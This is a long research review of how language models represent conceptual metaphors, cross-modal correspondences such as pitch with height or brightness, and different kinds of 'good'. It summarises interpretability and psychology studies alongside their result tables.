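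The researchers also compared five professions by role. For example, a doctor, patient and clinic correspond to a lawyer, client and law firm. They then repeated everything in two models with about 32 billion parameters each. The table shows the number of tested layers with more agreement than chance would explain, except in the last row, which counts pairs of professions.

| Comparison | Gemma 2 2B | OLMo 3.1 32B | Qwen3 32B |
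|---|---|---|---|
| Water and Celsius | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| IMPORTANCE IS SIZE | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| ARGUMENT IS WAR | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| IDEAS ARE FOOD | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Pairs of professions | 2 of 10 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The result for IDEAS ARE FOOD is fragile even in Gemma. Adding a concept's vector to the model's internal state should make the model write about that concept, but this failed for the pair "swallow" and "accept". When the researchers removed that pair, the agreement at layer 10 was no longer statistically significant. They attribute the loss of significance mainly to having too few pairs.

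They suggest that the professions failed to match because they are too similar to each other, so other relationships obscure the one between roles. If so, the least similar professions should have matched best. But the two pairs that matched in Gemma were medicine with dentistry and law with teaching, and law and teaching were one of the most similar pairs. Each profession also had only six roles, so a real effect would have been hard to detect.

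### What the matching arrangements could mean

Temperature, size and importance are all ordered scales, and any two scales that a model keeps in order will probably match better than shuffled ones. The match between size and importance might show only that the model ranks "tiny" below "colossal" and "trivial" below "momentous". To check this, researchers could compare size with a scale that people don't connect with it, such as the days from "Monday" to "Sunday". The words in ARGUMENT IS WAR have no obvious order, so this objection doesn't apply to them, and their match is the best evidence that the model's layout reflects a metaphor.

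The three metaphors also seem to share a slight common direction. The average cosine between corresponding moves ranged from 0.07 to 0.25, which means the angles were wide, but in every layer it was higher than in at least 95 per cent of the shuffled pairings. A model could therefore have both a shared direction and a shared arrangement, each to some degree.

The method has no trained parameters, so it can't learn a match that the model lacks. But the researchers chose which concepts to pair and chose to compare the differences between their vectors. When they compared the vectors themselves, they found agreement in Gemma for IMPORTANCE IS SIZE but not for the other two metaphors. Subtraction may therefore reveal a pattern that the model doesn't represent separately.

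The researchers acknowledge that evidence about a model's internal circuits would be needed to show that it uses these relationships. They cite a 2025 study of a counting task, in which part of a model aligned two distant sets of representations before comparing them. Similar evidence would be needed here. The usual intervention, pushing a representation along a direction, works badly when the domains have almost no direction in common.

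Pitch and height were not among the domains tested. The method could compare "squeak" and "rumble" with "attic" and "basement", but it would not reliably show whether high notes go with high or low positions. Reversing two moves leaves the angle between them unchanged, so a match that pairs high notes with low positions could score nearly as well as the right one. To see which ends go together, a researcher would also need to check for even a slight shared direction.

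### Linking words to recorded sounds

Another approach is to train a probe, a small program that learns to extract information from a model's representations. *What Do Language Models Hear?* (Ngo and Kim, 2024) used one to test whether text-only models represent what objects sound like.

The researchers took vectors for the names of sounds from several language models and word embeddings, usually by putting each name in a phrase like "the sound of harmonica". They took vectors for recordings from separate audio models. Their probe used two linear maps, one for text and one for audio, to send the vectors into a common space. Training moved each name closer to its own recordings and further from those of other sounds.

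Ngo and Kim trained the probe on 70 kinds of sound and tested it on 30 others. The probe ranked 144 names for each new recording, and Ngo and Kim counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the top three. Random guessing would be correct 2.08 per cent of the time.

The best combination, GPT-2 XL with the audio model PaSST, succeeded 25 per cent of the time. When Ngo and Kim shuffled the text vectors, success fell to about 2 per cent, so the probe couldn't have produced the match by itself. But even the best combination ranked the right name first only about 4 per cent of the time, so the match was rough.

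PaSST had also learned from human labels, including labels from the same collection of recordings. Training on these labels could have arranged its representations in a more human way. AudioMAE is a cleaner comparison because it learned from recordings without labels. Its results ranged from 6 to 10 per cent, still well above chance. Ngo and Kim point out that even AudioMAE was trained on recordings that included human speech, so it wasn't completely independent of language.

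The probe's successes may not depend on how things sound. It did well on bass guitars, which were close to other guitars in both the text and audio models, and on dishes, which were close to cutlery. A text model could put a bass guitar near an electric guitar because writers discuss them together, without representing the sound of either. The word embedding GloVe scored about 20 per cent with PaSST, not far behind the best language model. A better test for pitch would use low and high notes from one instrument, so that knowing the kind of object wouldn't help.

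A probe can also make a model look more organised than it is. This probe was trained on recordings that the language model had never received, and it could give extra weight to the parts of the text vectors that helped with the task. Testing it on new sounds shows that the pattern it found was general, but not that the language model uses that pattern to answer questions.

Ngo and Kim also tried a stricter probe that could only rotate or reflect one set of vectors to fit the other. This preserves the distances within each set, so the probe can't create second-order similarity. With PaSST, the stricter probe averaged 17 per cent across the text models, compared with 20 per cent for the main probe, so most of the match was already present in how the vectors were arranged. With PANN, another audio model, the stricter probe averaged 2 per cent, the same as guessing.

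### Do models of different senses converge?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that models are becoming more alike even when they learn from different kinds of data. They report that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly place the same items close together. They suggest that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, a text-only model could arrange items much as a model trained on images or sounds does.

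The study's main measure is mutual nearest neighbours. A language model receives 1,024 captions and a vision model receives the matching images. Each item's score is the proportion of its ten nearest neighbours that the two models share. If a photograph of a cat and its caption have three of their ten neighbours in common, that item scores 0.3. The final score is the average over all items. The measure uses no trained probe, so the score cannot come from a mapping learned from the paired examples.

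Even complete convergence would mean only that a language model arranges descriptions of sounds as an audio model arranges sounds, and descriptions of colours as a vision model arranges colours. It wouldn't establish a cross-modal correspondence, such as one between high sounds and bright colours.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that model size can distort comparisons between models' internal representations. Larger models usually have vectors with more dimensions, and with a limited number of items, some measures show similarity between such vectors even when they are unrelated. Larger models also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so extra layers give more chances of a high score by luck.

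To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the images and recalculated the best match each time. They set the new zero point at the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceeded, then rescaled the scores above it so that a perfect score stayed at 1. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and the zero point is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30), or about 0.14.

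They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its scores correlated with the language models' capability at .86 before the correction and .45 after it. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near .85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one.

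Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that agreement about neighbours reflects a deep similarity between models. A collection of only 1,024 items may include few vehicles, so two models can agree on a car's nearest neighbour simply because there are no better options. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make for the language model.

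When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection to 15 million items, the score for agreement between text and image models on ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores of at least 0.35. When the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of a fixed number, agreement between text and image models stayed stable as the collection grew. Text and image models therefore seem to match more in broad categories than in fine details.

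Koepke and colleagues also compared language models with an audio model, which is closer to the question of pitch. Stronger language models matched it no better than weaker ones. They suggest that the captions for the recordings may have been too short to carry much detail, so the result is weak evidence about what a text model could represent.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with Gröger's team about why some measures survive the correction. It argues that what matters is whether a measure compares relations or distances, not whether it covers nearby items or the whole collection. For each model, the paper finds the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, then measures how many links two models share. Agreement on these links survived the correction and generally increased with model capability,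 even though the links span the whole collection.

Agreement weakened when You and colleagues also required the linked items to be about the same distance apart in both models. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|log *a* − log *b*| / τ), where *a* and *b* are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ is the tolerance for mismatch. If one length is twice the other, the link counts for half when τ is 1 and for practically nothing when τ is 0.01. The models seemed to converge less as τ decreased.

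This loss of exact distances may not matter much for cross-modal correspondences, because they mostly match relative positions, such as the higher of two notes with the brighter of two lights. The loss of detail in large collections is more worrying, because a correspondence orders items within a category, such as shades of grey.

*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) describes another way measurement affects the conclusion. A caption is only one of many possible descriptions of a scene, and some language models represent different descriptions of the same scene more consistently than others. Correcting for this changed both the ranking of the models and the apparent effect of their size.

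Even real agreement between models may not mean that they are converging on reality. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure but suggest that it could come from the training methods, from how human brains process information, or from human surroundings on Earth. People write the captions and choose what to photograph, so both kinds of model learn from human interests. This objection matters less for correspondences, which are facts about people. A text-only model that picked up a human habit of matching high notes with bright lights would have learned the correspondence, even if nothing outside human perception connects the two.

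*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cautions that similar structure may be a spurious correlation, so it isn't enough to show what a model represents. The paper calls for task-based tests, which would also help show whether a model uses a correspondence.

### Asking a text model to see or hear

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, found that an instruction can change a model's representation of a caption, which all of the comparisons so far treat as fixed. They gave captions of images or sounds to text-only models from the Qwen3 family and asked each model to imagine either seeing or hearing what the caption described. The model then wrote a 128-token continuation. Wang and colleagues averaged the model's internal vectors over the continuation and used mutual nearest neighbours to compare them with those of a vision model, DINOv2, and an audio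 model, BEATs.

Asking the largest Qwen3 model to "see" moved its representations closer to those of the vision model and further from those of the audio model, and asking it to "hear" did the opposite. One caption described fried rice served in an omelette. Without an instruction, the caption's nearest neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea, apparently because the model had generated text about places. After the instruction to "see", the model generated text about shrimp, chicken and vegetables, and the neighbours were other foods.

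The effect depended on what the model wrote. When Wang and colleagues took the vectors from the caption alone, before the model wrote anything, the instructions reduced the match. Replacing the sensory words in longer continuations with neutral ones also reduced it. But the sensory words had to be appropriate, because adding ten random visual words to each caption worsened the match with the vision model.

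This method needs no trained probe either, but the continuation adds information that the caption's original representation may have lacked. A model that has read about fried rice can describe how it looks, and that description moves the dish's representation closer to those of other foods. The result is good evidence that text teaches models which visible details belong to which things, but weaker evidence that models arrange things by appearance without being prompted.

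With continuations of 256 tokens, either instruction improved the match with both the vision and audio models, compared with no instruction. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because many sounds come from things with a recognisable appearance, such as a barking dog. Associations with objects could also help a model link high pitch with small size. However, the researchers compared whole scenes and recordings, so the improvement doesn't show that the model connects particular features, such as pitch and brightness.

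To test whether imagining a scene helps with a task, the researchers also had a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters answer yes-or-no questions about images using only written captions. Its accuracy rose from 64.8 to 67.1 per cent when the prompt told it to imagine seeing the scene. This small improvement could come from the model reasoning more carefully about the caption instead of from its representations becoming more like those of a vision model. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change the representations directly while keeping the model's written continuation the same.

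## How good and bad are tied to height, brightness and pitch

English speakers often describe good things as high or bright and bad things as low or dark, as in "high hopes", "low morale", "bright futures" and "dark days". Lakoff and Johnson's GOOD IS UP is the best-studied of these patterns, and similar ones link goodness with brightness and the right-hand side. Good and bad aren't sensations, so these links are conceptual metaphors, not strictly cross-modal correspondences, but psychologists test them with much the same tasks. People also match high pitch with height and brightness. A model that learned all of these links might place good, high, bright and high-pitched at the same end of one scale.

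### Good words at the top of the screen

The best-known experiments are in *Why the Sunny Side Is Up* (Meier and Robinson, 2004). In the first, people judged whether words were positive or negative. They judged positive words faster when the words appeared higher on a computer screen, and negative words faster when they appeared lower. In a second study, evaluating a positive word drew people's attention to the upper part of the screen, and evaluating a negative word drew it to the lower part. A third study tested the reverse and found that positions did not prompt evaluations. This one-way link is less like the two-way correspondences that Spence and Di Stefano describe than like a metaphor, in which people use height to think about goodness but not the reverse.

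The main result has held up well for positive words but not for negative ones. When Muszyński, Bukowski and Durlik (2014) repeated the experiment in *"Sunny side is up", but is the cloudy side down?*, people again processed positive words faster at the top, but they were no faster with negative words at the bottom. Liu and Lupyan (2026), in *The unity of sense and mind*, review other experiments with the same pattern. They also describe a memory experiment in which people remembered pleasant pictures as higher on the screen than unpleasant ones.

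Liu and Lupyan list several experiments that link good with bright and bad with dark. Most of these experiments used words such as "gentle" and "devil", so the results may partly reflect associations between words, which a text-only model could also learn.

Not all idioms follow GOOD IS UP. In *When the sunny side is down*, Pacini and Barnard give the examples "She blew her top", where up is bad, and "He dropped his grudge", where down is good. A text-only model would learn these exceptions along with the general pattern.

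### Left-handers and the right-hand side

It is hard to tell whether GOOD IS UP comes from the body or from language, because both link good with up. People stand tall when they feel proud, and they also say they feel "up". Casasanto (2009), in *Embodiment of Abstract Concepts*, looked for a case where the two disagree and found one in left-handers.

Many languages and customs favour the right. English speakers praise a "right-hand man" and mock a dancer with "two left feet", and the Latin words for right and left gave English "dexterous" and "sinister". *Good and Bad in the Hands of Politicians* reports that Roman orators were told never to gesture with the left hand alone. But left-handers act more easily on their left side, and people tend to like what they can do easily.

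Casasanto gave students a drawing of a cartoon character with a box on either side. The character loved zebras but hated pandas, or the reverse. The students had to draw the good animal in the box that best represented good things and the bad animal in the other. Of the 104 students who did this version, 19 were left-handed. Right-handers tended to put the good animal on the right and left-handers on the left. Casasanto found the same pattern in four more experiments. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* describes one in which people chose between products or job candidates presented side by side.

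Yamada, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Where the ‘bad’ and the ‘good’ go*, repeated the zoo task with 2,222 people in 12 countries, who wrote the animals' initials instead of drawing them. Of the 154 left-handers, 58 per cent put the good animal on the left, and 61 per cent of the right-handers put it on the right. The effect is reliable but modest, since about four people in ten did the opposite.

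These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much language adds. Suppose handedness shifts each person's choice towards their dominant side by the same amount, and language and custom shift everyone's choice towards the right. The good animal went on the right for 60.8 per cent of right-handers and 41.6 per cent of left-handers. Half the difference, 9.6 percentage points, is the effect of handedness. The midpoint is 51.2 per cent, so the effect of everything the two groups share is only 1.2 points. With so few left-handers, that 1.2 could easily be off by a few points, but language and custom seem to have had little influence on this task.

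Yamada and colleagues conclude that individual experience, not culture, determines the association, but their table makes this less certain. The share of right-handers who put the good animal on the right ranged from 44 per cent in Iran to 77 per cent in India, too wide a gap to be chance. Writing direction doesn't fully explain the gap, because Hebrew is written from right to left, like Persian, yet the share in Israel was 65 per cent.

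The evidence that handedness matters is stronger, because changing how people use their hands can change which side they associate with good. *When left is "Right"* (Casasanto and Chrysikou, 2011) found that right-handers who had lost the use of their right hand after a stroke associated good with the left. Healthy right-handers can also switch sides after their left hand has been the more skilful one for only a few minutes, according to *When Left is ‘Right’* (Max Planck Society, 2011).

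A text-only model has no dominant hand, so if it has learned any link between goodness and side, it should associate good with the right, as idioms do. That link would still come indirectly from people's bodies if, as Casasanto suggests, idioms favour the right because most people are right-handed.

The shared-word problem applies to tests of this prediction too. Because "right" also means "correct", a model could put good things in "the right box" without associating goodness with that side. A researcher could avoid the word by placing the boxes at three o'clock and nine o'clock, and could vary which one the prompt mentions first. The prompt also shouldn't say that anyone is left-handed, because researchers had cited Casasanto's paper more than 900 times by 2024 and a model may repeat the finding from its training text.

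The prediction isn't completely certain either. Yamada and colleagues report that Casasanto also suggested that people who read from left to right may treat the leftmost item as first and therefore best. A model could learn that association from text too, which would lead it to favour the left.

### Experience, feeling or default words

Researchers have three main explanations for links like GOOD IS UP, and a text-only model is in a different position under each.

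Lakoff and Johnson argue that the metaphors come from bodily experience. In their view, people learn to connect up with good because their posture changes with their mood, and the connection then enters language. Casasanto cites an experiment in which people kept working on a puzzle for longer after sitting upright than after slouching. But the height effect also appears with words such as "polite" and "rude", and no obvious bodily experience connects politeness with height. Casasanto therefore takes seriously the possibility that people learn GOOD IS UP from phrases like "a high ideal". People may have needed bodily experience to coin such phrases but not to learn them. If so, a text-only model could learn the metaphor much as a child does.

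The link could also come from a shared feeling. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential, in which people rate a word or object on scales between opposites, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. He found that three dimensions account for much of the variation in the ratings: evaluation (how good something seems), potency (how strong) and activity (how lively). People may match things from different senses because they rate them similarly on these dimensions.

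Matches between music and colour fit this explanation well. Liu and Lupyan describe a study in which faster music went with redder colours, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the emotions the music and colours conveyed. The explanation also covers matches that nobody is likely to have learned directly. When Liu and Lupyan asked people what job a flute would be, 20 per cent said "teacher", although only 7 per cent name that job when they just list jobs.

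A text-only model can use this route without having feelings, as long as it learns which things people describe as pleasant, strong or lively. Text seems to be especially informative about pleasantness, judging by the groups in Alvarado and colleagues' word network and the letter profiles that Zhao obtained from chatbots.

An example with invented ratings shows how the three dimensions could produce some links but not others. The ratings for evaluation, potency and activity, in that order, are (3, 0, 0) for "good", (2, −1, 1) for white, (−2, 1, −1) for black, (0, −2, 2) for a high note and (0, 2, −2) for a low note. The distance between two items is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their ratings, so the distance from the high note to white is √(4 + 1 + 1), or about 2.4.

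| | White | Black | High note | Low note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 1.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| High note | 2.4 | 4.7 | – | 5.7 |

White is closer than black to both "good" and the high note, but "good" is equally far from the high and low notes. Such links need not be transitive, because they can depend on different dimensions. White resembles "good" in evaluation and the high note in potency and activity.

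The third explanation, polarity correspondence, starts from the observation that most pairs of opposites have a default end. It does not involve posture or feeling. "How tall is she?" is a neutral question, but "How short is she?" implies that she is short. Similarly, English has the word "unhappy" but not "unsad". On this account, people respond faster when two default ends coincide, as "good" and "high" do, but not when the other two ends coincide. This would explain why so many experiments find an advantage for good words at the top but not for bad words at the bottom.

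Liu and Lupyan cite an experiment that supports this account. Lakens and colleagues made negative words more frequent than positive ones, so that "bad" became the default during the task, and the advantage for positive words at the top disappeared. It would be surprising if a link built up over years of bodily experience were so easy to remove. However, the experiment shows only that frequency can mask the link, not that frequency created it.

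Polarity correspondence matters most for text-only models because everything it requires is in the text. Writers generally use "good" more than "bad" and "high" more than "low". They ask "how high", call the whole scale "height", and put the default word first in phrases such as "good and bad". A model could learn from these patterns that "good" and "high" are both defaults, and so treat them alike, without learning anything about space, posture or mood.

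Differences in word frequency could also mislead researchers who use semantic projection. If a word's vector partly reflects how common the word is, subtracting "bad" from "good" gives a direction that runs partly from rare words to common ones, and so does subtracting "low" from "high". The two directions would then overlap even if the model had never linked goodness with height. Researchers could guard against this by using pairs in which the word for the higher place isn't the more common one, such as "attic" and "basement".

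### Testing default words with pitch

Dolscheid and Casasanto (2015), in *Spatial Congruity Effects Reveal Metaphorical Thinking, not Polarity Correspondence*, tested whether default ends alone could explain the pitch-height mapping. In their experiment, 24 English speakers heard two tones, of 262 and 440 hertz, and pressed a button to label each one. The labels were "high" and "low" in some blocks and "front" and "back" in others. The higher tone sometimes took the default label ("high" or "front") and sometimes the other one.

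"Front" is the default end of its pair, as "high" is, so polarity correspondence predicts that people should be quicker to call the higher tone "front" than "back", but they weren't. The assignment of words to tones mattered only for "high" and "low", where an effect is unsurprising because one assignment required people to call a high note "low".

A second experiment, with another 24 people, avoided that problem by using words that English speakers don't apply to pitch. People were faster when the higher tone was "tall" and the lower one "short", but "big" and "small" made no reliable difference. Dolscheid and Casasanto conclude that a label has to bring vertical space to mind to affect speed, and that being the default word in a pair isn't enough. They also found no sign that the effect was weaker for low tones than for high ones, although polarity correspondence predicts that it should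 be.

The results count against polarity correspondence as a full explanation of why people link pitch with height. They don't show that the mapping is independent of language, because "tall" and "high" have similar meanings and appear in similar sentences, so the effect of one could spread to the other. The experiments also didn't test good and bad, for which there is better evidence of polarity correspondence.

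The same reasoning can be used to test models. "Big" and "thick" are the default ends of their scales. If "high" is the default for pitch, a model that matched words by their default ends would call high notes big and thick, whereas people call them small and thin. But supporters of polarity correspondence have argued that the default end of pitch may change with context, which would make the account hard to refute in both people and models.

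### Six tones in four countries

If goodness and pitch were both tied to height in the same way, higher notes should sound better. In *The vertical symphony*, Marmolejo-Ramos, Tirado and colleagues (2026) tested how pitch relates to pleasantness and position, using six tones from 40 to 2,308 hertz and participants in Japan, Poland, Spain and Sweden.

In the first experiment, 63 people used a slider from −200 to 200 to rate how positive or negative each tone sounded. The table shows the estimated difference between each tone's rating and the lowest tone's rating.

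| Tone (hertz) | Rating compared with the lowest tone |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0 |
| 90 | +40 |
| 202 | +93 |
| 456 | +104 |
| 1,026 | +11 |
| 2,308 | −37 |

People preferred the two middle tones, which lie on either side of middle C. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues suggest that very low tones sound rough and very high ones sharp or hissing, and that people find both annoying.

In the second experiment, 70 people placed a coloured triangle for each tone inside a square on a screen. They put higher tones higher up, and the vertical gap between the highest and lowest tones was more than half the square's height. Pitch had no reliable effect on how far left or right they put the triangles.

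These results suggest that pleasantness doesn't explain why people place high notes high. The highest tone was rated the least pleasant, yet participants placed it at the top of the square. However, the two experiments used different groups of people, and neither asked anyone to match pleasantness with position.

Swedish participants placed all the tones slightly lower on average. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues connect this with the Swedish habit of calling high notes "light" and low notes "dark". But placing every tone lower doesn't weaken the link between pitch and height, so the difference is poor evidence for an effect of language.

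The third experiment tested for an automatic effect in about 90 people. They identified a faint letter, either *M* or *W*, at various positions on the screen while an irrelevant tone played. The tone's pitch made no difference to how fast they identified high or low letters. The researchers suggest that the faint letters took up so much attention that people ignored the tones. The result is therefore inconclusive, but the strong result came from a task in which people could replay the tones, compare them and work out a sensible order.

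Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues also argue that their results favour metaphor over polarity correspondence, because people who mapped pitch strongly onto height did not map it strongly onto left and right. This is a weak test because the group as a whole showed no left-right mapping, so there was little for the vertical mapping to correlate with.

### Why "day" works and "good" doesn't

*Congruency of color–sound crossmodal correspondence interacts with color and sound discrimination* (Miyamoto, Taniyama and colleagues, 2023) reports that "good" and "bad" did not interfere with people's sorting of high and low tones in the experiment where "day" and "night" did. That experiment appears to come from a 1999 paper by Gail Martino and Lawrence Marks, which Liu and Lupyan cite for the "day" and "night" result.

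People associate "good" with brightness and brightness with high pitch. If these links were transitive, "good" should have sped up responses to high tones. Miyamoto and colleagues conclude that a word affects the task only if its direct meaning concerns lightness. The invented ratings above suggest that brightness may instead resemble goodness in one respect and high pitch in another.

This null result covers only one pair of words, and a chain of two links may produce an effect too weak to detect. However, Weger and colleagues reported a result with tones in 2007 that fits GOOD IS UP.

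Good and bad therefore seem to share a scale with height and brightness, at least at the positive end, but not with pitch. Pitch rises steadily with height, while pleasantness peaks in the middle of the pitch range. Whether people associate good with left or right depends largely on which hand they use more easily, and seems to have little to do with pitch in non-musicians.

A text-only model may not keep these links as separate as people do. "Good", "high" and "bright" are each the default word in a pair of opposites, and writers use "high" for both notes and hopes. If a model did put high-pitched sounds at the good end of a single scale, these habits of wording would be the most likely reasons. Researchers could check whether a model does this by asking it about a shriek, which is high-pitched but unpleasant.

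## How models represent different kinds of good

English speakers call kind acts, sharp knives, beautiful songs and well-formed sentences "good". People know that these are different kinds of good, but a model trained on text might not distinguish them, because writers use the same word for them all. Pitch and height pose the same shared-word problem.

### Three ways to arrange "good"

A model could score acts, songs and sentences along one direction for goodness in general. It could have a separate direction for each kind of good. Or it could keep the kinds apart but arrange each in the same pattern, as *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* found for metaphors such as ARGUMENT IS WAR.

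Researchers can tell these apart by writing sentences that vary independently in two kinds of good, such as morality and grammar. They ask the model to rate each sentence on both, then reverse the direction in its activations that represents morality and ask again.

| Structure | Moral and grammatical ratings | Effect of reversing the moral direction |
|---|---|---|
| One general direction | Strongly correlated | Grammatical ratings reverse too |
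| Separate directions | Uncorrelated | Grammatical ratings stay the same |
| Separate domains with matching patterns | Uncorrelated | Grammatical ratings stay the same |

The last two make the same predictions, so telling them apart would require comparing distances within each domain. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this for kinds of good.

Directions can also partly overlap. If the cosine between two directions is 0.3, moving a representation 10 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other. Most of the evidence suggests this kind of partial overlap.

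### Good, beautiful and kind in word vectors

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for Osgood's three dimensions in the vectors that tokens start with. They took 301 words and 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, from a survey in which Americans had rated the words on those scales. They then scored the same words in Google's Gemma 3 models by semantic projection, using ten pairs of opposites for each scale. The correlations between these scores and people's ratings ranged from .3 to .7.

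The top three dimensions accounted for 40 to 55 per cent of the variation in the projections, compared with about 11 per cent for any three dimensions if the 28 scales were independent. The first was clearly evaluation, or how good something seems, and the third was roughly activity. The second was a poor match for potency. It ran from "plain" to "spicy" and was most closely tied to the scales blank–colourful and bland–savoury. This looks like a link between sight and taste, although people also call a room or a colour scheme "bland".

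Kozlowski and colleagues then shifted a word's vector along one scale and asked the model about another. When they moved "winter" towards "beautiful", the model became more likely to call winter kind. Across all pairs of scales, this side effect grew with the cosine between the two scales' directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, it averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. But many pairs had a cosine below 0.05, so the scales don't all share one general direction either.

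The researchers argue that the overlap accurately reflects what people mean. People's ratings overlap in much the same pattern, and more strongly than the model's projections do. When the researchers applied a transformation that reduces the overlap, the average match with people's ratings fell by about 20 per cent.

Valence also affects which words a model groups together. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 starting vectors of RoBERTa, an early language model, into 200 clusters. In 27 clusters, the words' pleasantness ratings differed from the overall distribution by more than chance would explain. One cluster contained "horrible", "disgusting" and "ridiculous", and 79 per cent of its rated words scored below 4 on a nine-point pleasantness scale, compared with 18 per cent of all rated words. Another contained "incredible", "fantastic"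 and "magnificent".

These clusters mix moral, aesthetic and practical judgements, but so do the words in them, since a meal, a crime and a plan can all be called horrible. Grindrod and Grindrod also caution that a cluster may reflect some other property that goes along with pleasantness.

### From feeling good to choosing

Researchers have found similar patterns in the vectors that models compute while reading. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) identified representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) looked for the same structure in two smaller open models. Emotions differed most along a direction that correlated with their pleasantness at .76 in one model and .83 in the other, compared with .81 in Claude. The next direction correlated only weakly with arousal, or how energetic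 an emotion is (.45 at most).

*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found a pleasantness direction from about 450 sentences that nobody had labelled as positive or negative. It reports the same direction in models of images, sound and brain recordings, but the researchers refitted it for each. The result shows that emotions vary mainly in pleasantness in all these models, which is closer to a matching pattern than to a single shared direction. The image model, CLIP, also learned from captions, so it isn't independent of language.

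All of these directions come from material about emotions, so they can't show whether a model uses the same direction for moral or practical good. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether pleasantness affects what a model chooses. To build a direction, they took the average representation of passages about states such as contentment and relief, and subtracted the average for passages about states such as distress and dread. Then they had each model write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2".

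In the most careful version, the model first wrote all the text without interference. The researchers then had it reread the text and pushed its representations along the pleasantness direction only during the passages about one zone. They stopped pushing before asking the model to choose a zone. Five of seven open models reliably favoured a zone after a positive push and avoided it after a negative one, although the words were identical.

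The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the models seem to have treated the pleasantness as a property of the place. In OLMo 2 32B, the effect was nearly absent after training on text alone. It emerged mainly during preference training, in which developers train a model towards the better of two answers. A model may therefore learn from text which things are pleasant without learning to choose them.

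### Rating the grammar of good and bad deeds

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya's *Value Entanglement* (2026) is the most direct test of whether models distinguish between kinds of good. They took 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. The least grammatical version of "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" was "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". Morality and grammar varied independently across the resulting 68 sentences.

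Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences from −10 to 10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of .05, so people judged grammar almost independently of whether the act was right or wrong.

The models received similar instructions. In 11 of the 31 models in the main comparison, moral and grammatical ratings were significantly correlated. The correlation was .46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a text-only model, .40 for Gemma 3 27B and .33 for Gemma 2 9B. Cho and colleagues use the term "value entanglement" for cases where a model conflates different kinds of good. For example, Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, while people gave it 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water that, as quoted, contains a small error ("my retirement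 saving").

The influence was almost entirely in one direction. Models' moral ratings correlated with people's at .91 or more and were hardly affected by grammatical errors. If the models had a single scale of goodness, the kidney donor should have seemed less virtuous when the text contained errors, but the errors didn't have that effect.

### Pricing a watch at the scene of a crime

To test economic value, Cho and colleagues added an irrelevant object to each of the 17 scenes and varied its price across four levels. The kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which could be a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega. The person selling fake cancer medicine sells it next to a wall clock from either IKEA or a luxury watchmaker. Price and morality were again almost uncorrelated (.05), but in 19 of the 31 models, ratings of the object's economic value correlated significantly with ratings of the act's morality.

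The table shows results for some of the models, including GPT-3.5, which was not in the main comparison. A model that distinguished the kinds of good would score near 0 in the first and third columns and near 1 in the others.

| Model | Grammar ratings with human moral ratings | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Economic ratings with moral ratings | Economic ratings with actual price |
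|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | .56 | .70 | .46 | .31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .45 | .72 | .73 | .30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .39 | .81 | .89 | .15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .09 | .96 | .46 | .61 |
| GPT-5.4 | .07 | .96 | .03 | .95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .06 | .98 | .00 | .94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .09 | .96 | −.01 | .96 |

The strongest models showed neither effect. Cho and colleagues describe the grammatical effect as absent from closed models, whose developers don't release their weights, but GPT-3.5 is closed and had a larger effect than most open models. Some open models, such as Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, showed almost no grammatical effect. The number of parameters made little difference, and models from the same family tended to be similar, so how developers train a model probably matters more than its size.

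The economic result is harder to interpret than the grammatical one. Nobody asked people to rate the objects, so the comparison is with shop prices. People might also undervalue a clock they read about in a scene of fraud. The question was confusing too, because "the purchasable good involved in the scenario" could mean the clock or the fake medicine, and because it used negative numbers for cheap things.

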